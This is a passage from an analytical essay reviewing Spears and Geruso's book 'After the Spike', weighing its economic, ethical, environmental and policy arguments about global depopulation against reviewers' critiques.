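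The economist Noah Smith doubts that this mechanism works in general. On his blog, Noahpinion, he argues that companies buy robots and AI because they expect to sell what they produce, and fewer people means fewer customers. He thinks this is probably why immigration usually has almost no effect on wages, since immigrants add to demand as well as to the supply of labour. Smith's argument about demand is close to Spears's point about sandwiches.

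Total output held up in the countries that Acemoglu and colleagues studied, so smaller populations there evidently didn't cause spending to collapse. But those countries could export their high-tech goods, which the world as a whole can't do.

AI weakens the argument about fixed costs in one respect. At a birth rate of 1.6, the number of potential customers eventually falls by 8% a decade. If AI cut the fixed cost of a service by 8% a decade, which isn't a demanding target, the remaining customers could keep it going without each paying more. AI would help less with treatments for very rare diseases, because a clinical trial needs patients as well as money.

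Demand also affects the supply of machine researchers, since someone has to pay for their chips and electricity. Suppose the world spends a constant share of its income on them and their price falls at a rate p. Income per person grows at g while the population shrinks at η, so the world's total income grows at g − η. The number of machine researchers then grows at m = g − η + p. Putting that into g = λm/β gives

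g = λ(p − η)/(β − λ)

If λ = 1, β = 3 and the price falls by 5% a year, income per person grows by 2% a year when the population shrinks by 1% a year, and by 2.5% when it is stable. People get richer without limit in both cases, but after a century those in the shrinking population are nearly 40% poorer than they would have been in a stable one. So population still matters to progress, even with perfect machine researchers, if the money for them comes from an economy whose size depends on the number of people. For population to stop mattering, AI would have to replace ordinary workers too, so that total income no longer depended on it.

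This makes demand a better reply for Spears than the complement argument, because it holds even if AI can do all of the research. But as long as the price of machine research falls faster than the population does, it implies that living standards would rise more slowly, not stop rising. The price of computing has fallen much faster than 1% a year for decades.

### Decades to find out

*Is progress possible in an empty world?* (Pethokoukis, 2026) describes the rise of smart machines and the decline of humanity as happening at the same time. But the UN expects the population to peak in the 2080s, and even Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, whose paper Pethokoukis discusses, put the peak around 2056. In the version of Jones's model without AI, fifty years of decline at 1% a year leave people 6% poorer than they would have been. If the decline began at the UN's peak, the loss would reach 6% in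 the 2130s, and even if it began around 2056, the loss would not reach 6% until next century.

AI is changing far faster than the population is. Even if machine research grew by only 6% a year from now on, there would be about thirty times as much of it by the time the UN expects the population to peak. People alive then should know whether some part of research still needs humans, and they will be much better able to judge how much progress they would lose with a smaller population.

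Waiting to see whether AI can make up for the missing people would leave society poorer if it could not, because higher birth rates take at least a generation to produce more researchers. The loss would be fairly small at first. In the model without AI, a population that stabilized only after halving would be 11% poorer after a century than one that had been stable throughout.

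## Future lives, the environment and the reviewers' verdicts

Even if AI kept living standards rising in a shrinking world, billions of people who could have had good lives would never exist. Spears and Geruso count that as a loss. Their eighth chapter defends the principle that "more good is better", meaning that a future with more good lives is better than one with fewer, other things being equal.

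Fewer than 30 billion more people will ever be born if the population follows the path of the Spike. A stable population of 10 billion who each lived to 100 would have 100 million births a year and would pass that total in three centuries. Even a stable population of 2 billion would pass it in fifteen centuries. Spears told Mounk that the chance to live a good life "does count for something", but he did not say that it outweighs everything else. He also does not think anyone has a duty to provide such lives. The book compares having a child to donating a kidney, which does good but which nobody is obliged to do.

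### Judging by the average

Many people feel that the size of a population doesn't matter as long as its members live well. One way to make this precise is to judge a future by average wellbeing. Spears asked Mounk's listeners to imagine a girl born next year in Uttar Pradesh. Her family is poor but loves her. She avoids serious illness, enjoys school, perhaps becomes a nurse, and has an arranged marriage that turns out well. She is glad to be alive, but her wellbeing is below the average for everyone who ever lives. Anyone who judges by the average has to say her birth made the world worse.

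The problem is built into the arithmetic. Adding a person with wellbeing w to n people whose average is a changes the average by

(w − a)/(n + 1)

which is negative whenever w is below a, however good the new life is. By the same formula, a miserable person's birth improves the world if everyone else is more miserable still. These are good reasons to reject the average as a measure of how well the world is going.

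Spears concludes more broadly that any measure that ignores the number of lives must fail. The example doesn't prove this, because someone could hold that the nurse's birth made the world neither better nor worse.

### People who never exist

Jan Narveson, a philosopher who defended this kind of neutrality in the 1970s, thought we have a moral duty to make people happy but no duty to create happy people. If the nurse had never been born, she would not have been there to miss her job or her phone calls with her siblings. On this view, an empty future after the Spike deprives nobody of anything.

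Spears and Geruso answer with a thought experiment in which half the people you know and love had never existed. You wouldn't miss them, but you are surely right to be glad that they do exist. Mounk offered another, in which a world of a billion thriving people seems plainly better than a world of only ten people. Neither is decisive. The first relies on love for particular people, which nobody can feel for someone who was never conceived. Mounk's relies partly on the "variety of human experience", and a world of 10 billion may not be much more varied than one of 1 billion.

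Neutrality faces the non-identity problem, though. Suppose a government decides not to clean up a long-lived pollutant. That decision changes who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few centuries entirely different people exist. If their lives are worth living, the pollution has made none of them worse off, because they wouldn't have existed without that decision. *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views* (2024) argues that such cases are a problem for every version of the view that we may create happy people but needn't do so. If someone welcomes depopulation for the environment's sake on the ground that unborn people lose nothing, the same reasoning undermines the case for leaving distant generations a clean planet.

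A critic might instead accept that extra lives matter but object that many of them would be terrible. At today's rates, a population five times as large would have five times as many people who are tortured or severely depressed. It would also eat about five times as many farmed animals, whose suffering should count too. Progress may lower all these rates, as Spears and Geruso hope, but their moral argument depends on the good continuing to outweigh the bad.

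### The Repugnant Conclusion

Ranking populations by total wellbeing also has a strange implication. Ten billion people with a wellbeing of 100 each have a total of 1,000 billion. Two trillion people with a wellbeing of 1 each, whose lives are barely worth living, have a total of 2,000 billion, so the second world ranks as better. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the name "Repugnant Conclusion" to the general claim that, however large and happy a population is, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better.

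The book discusses the problem in a "Repugnant Appendix", and Spears has also published several academic papers on it. In *Why the repugnant conclusion is inescapable*, Spears and Budolfson (2018) argue that all the leading theories imply an even worse version of it, including the theory that only average wellbeing matters. For example, suppose 10 billion people already have miserable lives, at −10 each. Adding 1 billion excellent lives at 100 each raises the average to 0, while adding 990 billion barely good lives at 1 each raises it to 0.89, so by that theory, adding the barely good lives is better.

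If every theory has some implication like this, having one can't be enough to rule a theory out. Twenty-nine scholars, including several prominent philosophers, endorsed that position in a joint statement by Spears, Zuber and colleagues, *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?* This defence is reasonable, but it doesn't show that all the theories are equally repugnant. Unlike Parfit's original comparison, the example above depends on starting with a miserable population.

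The puzzle matters less for the choice the book is about, which doesn't involve trillions of barely good lives. In a chapter for *The Oxford Handbook of Population Ethics*, Spears and Budolfson similarly argue that policymakers don't have to wait for philosophers to settle such questions. Spears told Mounk that stabilization does better on both the average and the total, so there is no need to decide how to trade one against the other. This depends on the economic argument that people in a larger population raise one another's living standards. If people in a less populated world lived better, perhaps because it was less crowded and had more wilderness, the two measures would conflict, and Spears and Geruso would need to say how much quality of life they would give up for more lives.

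### Too late for the climate

Spears argues that depopulation would come too late to help the climate, although many people's first reaction is that it would help. A child born today will be deciding whether to have children around 2055, and the world needs to cut its emissions much faster than that. He accepts that humanity would probably have a smaller climate crisis if there had been fewer people all along. "After the Spike" also points out that once emissions per person reach zero, 9 billion people emit no more than 8 billion.

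On Hear This Idea, Spears said that he and Geruso had tested the point under assumptions that favoured their opponents. They compared the likely path of depopulation with stabilization at about 11 billion people, which would be practically impossible to achieve, and assumed that decarbonization would take another hundred years. Population still made only a "tiny fractional difference" to the final temperature. *Is Less Really More?*, their paper with colleagues, makes a similar comparison and finds that temperatures would differ by less than 0.1°C between two populations billions of people apart in 2200.

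A rough calculation gives about the same answer. Carbon dioxide emissions are now about 5 tonnes per person per year. Suppose they fall steadily to zero over a century, while the gap between the two populations grows steadily from nothing to 1.5 billion people. The larger population emits only 125 billion tonnes more in total, because emissions per person are low by the time the gap is large. At the usual estimate of 0.45°C of warming per trillion tonnes, that adds about 0.06°C. Everyone else's emissions over the same century would add about 1°C.

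Dave Karpf, who studies political communication, complains in a hostile review that Spears and Geruso never consider that the world might miss its climate targets (Karpf, in *Defusing the Depopulation Bomb*). The hundred-year case answers him well. The argument would fail only if emissions never got close to zero. If they stayed at 1 tonne per person, then once the two populations were 5 billion apart, the larger one would cause over 0.2°C more warming every century than the smaller one.

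The book's historical evidence concerns other kinds of pollution. In 2013, Beijing recorded an air quality reading of 755 on a scale that normally stops at 500. Over the next decade, China's population grew by 50 million while its particulate pollution fell by half. Geruso also told Mounk that the United States removed lead from its air in the 1970s by regulating leaded petrol, without waiting for the number of drivers to fall.

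These cases show that governments can clean up pollution much faster than population changes, but they are weak evidence on whether population matters once it has changed a lot. China's population grew by only about 4% in that decade, whereas the Spike involves a fall of 80% or more. With no population growth, China's pollution would have fallen by about 52% instead of 50%.

### Land and wildlife

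The timing argument works well for climate because people can get energy without emitting carbon, but they can't get food without land. Farming uses about 4.8 billion hectares, or nearly 0.6 hectares per person. At that rate, a world of 2 billion people would need about 1.2 billion hectares and could return an area larger than Africa to wildlife. That benefit would be as valuable in 2300 as it is now.

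The Australian economist John Quiggin comes closest to making this case. In *If something can’t go on forever, it will stop* (2025), he imagines a world of a billion people with a population density like that of urban and regional Australia. It would have room for a city the size of London on every continent and dozens the size of Sydney, and people could leave half the world to nature. In *Population collapse?* (Nater, 2025), Population Connection, an American group that campaigns on population growth, also rejects the book's view of population pressure.

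Spears and Geruso could reply that changing what people do works here too. Most farmland is pasture or grows feed for animals, so eating less meat would free a great deal of land without waiting centuries for the population to fall. Species that die out before the population peaks also won't benefit from its decline. Both points are right, but fewer people would still need less land at any given diet and crop yield. Reason notes in its review that daily calories per person have risen by more than a third since the 1960s. This shows that Paul Ehrlich's predictions of famine in *The Population Bomb* were wrong, but it doesn't show that wildlife has enough room.

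Land is therefore a good reason to want a smaller population, but not an endlessly shrinking one. Quiggin's world of a billion people, if it held steady, would count as stabilization by Spears and Geruso's definition. Spears has said that a stable world of 4 billion would be consistent with the book. But his moral principle may not allow such indifference about size, because if more good lives are better, a stable population of 10 billion has a large advantage over one of 1 billion. Karpf makes a related complaint that the arguments for stabilization work equally well for a massive increase.

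### Where the reviewers disagree

Jennifer Sciubba (2026), who heads the Population Reference Bureau, accepts the climate argument in *The Depopulation Panic*, a review for Foreign Affairs, agreeing that depopulation "won't arrive in time to heal the environment". She also welcomes a book that defends individual rights when much talk of raising birth rates is xenophobic or misogynistic. Her main doubt about the moral argument is that it is a weak guide to action.

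Quiggin disputes the urgency. He expects the population to halve each century after 2100 and reach about a billion around 2400. The rich countries of the OECD, which ran a largely self-sufficient modern economy, had fewer than a billion people until 1980. He estimates that about 600 million people could supply the United States with its present goods and services and support the people who make them. The writer Charlie Stross has put the minimum for a technological civilization at 100 million, and Quiggin thinks the world won't fall that low for nearly a thousand years. At his own rate of decline it would happen around 2760, which is still more than 700 years away.

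This is a convincing answer to anyone who fears that a billion people couldn't keep a modern economy running. But the book claims that they would make less progress than a larger population, and Quiggin's figures don't test that. He is also confident that distant descendants would act in time, which assumes that they would know how to raise birth rates, although he agrees that no policy yet raises them by much.

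The philosopher Richard Chappell admires the book but raises a different problem with its case for acting early. In *Review (#2/2) of After the Spike*, he points out that if societies learn to raise birth rates, they needn't stop at replacement. A population that recovered late could grow back to whatever size people wanted, so delay wouldn't have to leave it permanently smaller, although the people who would have lived in the meantime would never have been born.

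Ageing divides the reviewers too. Paul Morland, who writes on demography, agrees that decline would be bad but thinks Spears and Geruso wrongly dismiss the cost of supporting old people. In *Older, Not Wiser*, he notes that Japan had eight or nine workers for every retiree in 1960 and has two today. Quiggin praises Spears and Geruso for dismissing the cost, because governments can change pensions and retirement ages much faster than birth rates.

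Most of the change Morland describes would happen under stabilization too. If everyone lived to 85 and worked from 20 to 65, a stable population would have 2.25 workers per retiree, and one shrinking by 1% a year would have about 1.6. The difference is a real and lasting disadvantage of depopulation, and the book could have given it more attention. But stabilization wouldn't restore a ratio close to Japan's in 1960.

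Newspaper reviewers were mostly kinder. Greg Ip in the Wall Street Journal called the book "provocative", and Farrah Jarral in the Guardian found it a "persuasive debunking of demographic myths". Michael Le Page, whose New Scientist review was titled *Think of the children*, recommended it to anyone who thinks a falling population is a good thing. The book's publisher selected those lines to promote it, so they are a poor guide to any reservations the reviewers had. Tom Calver of the Sunday Times, whose review Spears and Geruso list on their After the Spike website, found their account of progress convincing. Jacobin's *Why Should We Worry About Declining Birth Rates?* (2025) considers the forecast plausible but the philosophy "questionable", and isn't persuaded that decline would be disastrous.

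### What could raise birth rates

Spears and Geruso reject coercion on principle, and they also think it doesn't work. Their tenth chapter compares China's birth rate under the one-child policy with the rates in South Korea, Taiwan, Thailand and Hong Kong, which had no such policy, and in Romania, which outlawed abortion to increase births. Chappell says it isn't obvious from the trend lines which governments used force. The chapter compares national trends over decades, and coercion can do terrible harm without changing them. Sciubba recalls that Peru forcibly sterilized some 300,000 women in the 1990s.

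They doubt that money is enough either. Birth rates are lower in richer countries and have fallen as countries grew richer. Spears also cites research in which young women who won a lottery didn't have more children than those who played and lost. Fertility trends were not clearly different in American states where housing and childcare costs rose faster. The authors suspect that the expense deters people from having children less than the other things they would have to give up.

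Sciubba disagrees about the evidence and says researchers know that the expense of raising a family holds birth rates down. Both could be partly right, since a subsidy might lead to some extra births but still leave the birth rate far below replacement. If policy raised the long-run birth rate from 1.6 to 1.7, the fall from 10 billion people to 2 billion would take about 245 years instead of 190, giving societies another half-century to find something better. Karpf thinks small effects over a long period are enough, and that governments should provide parental leave, preschool and affordable housing anyway because they would help families now.

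Chappell would go much further. He cites the economist Robin Hanson's calculation that American government debt, including promised benefits, comes to between $300,000 and $730,000 per citizen. In principle, a government could spend up to that amount for each extra birth it brings about and recover the money through the child's future taxes. Chappell adds that this probably works only if the government doesn't promise the new citizens the same benefits in old age. He also wants society to honour parents as America honours veterans, and to stop expecting them to be perfect.

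The book proposes no programme. Life & Letters (2025), a University of Texas magazine, tells readers they won't find policy interventions in it, and Catholic World Report calls the book "frustrating", partly because its analysis of cures is less persuasive than its warning. Spears and Geruso's most hopeful evidence is that France's birth rate is more than twice South Korea's, although pregnancy is legally a free choice in both countries. Society can evidently make a large difference to birth rates without force, but France is still below replacement, so it isn't a model for stabilization.

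Critics also worry about who will use the argument. Karpf points out that Elon Musk, the best-known advocate of higher birth rates, donated $10 million towards Spears and Geruso's research in 2021, and that they thank the Musk Foundation in the book but never discuss Musk himself. Sciubba fears that governments will treat having children as a civic duty and restrict contraception. Spears and Geruso answer in their prologue that people with agendas of nationalism and control are already talking about low birth rates, and that staying silent would leave the subject to them. That is a good reason to write the book, but it would be a better one if they had proposed something specific for sympathetic readers to support.

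Sciubba suggests a research agenda, which would be easier for Spears and Geruso to provide than a full programme. It would cover why housing has become so expensive, whether regulation limits the supply of childcare, and how work cultures discourage parental leave. The lack of proven answers isn't the authors' fault. An academic review, *Review of After the Spike by Dean Spears and Michael Geruso*, discusses how hard it is to provide evidence about what would stabilize the world's population. But Spears and Geruso could have said which ideas most deserve testing.

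Someone can argue that stabilization would be better than depopulation without having a policy to achieve it, just as someone can show that a disease is harmful before anyone has a cure. But the case for pursuing stabilization does need a policy, because raising birth rates would cost money and place more demands on parents, especially women, and these burdens could outweigh the benefits. Spears and Geruso rule out any policy that would set back gender equity. Until someone finds a policy that raises birth rates far enough within that limit, nobody can tell whether people could freely choose the future Spears and Geruso prefer.
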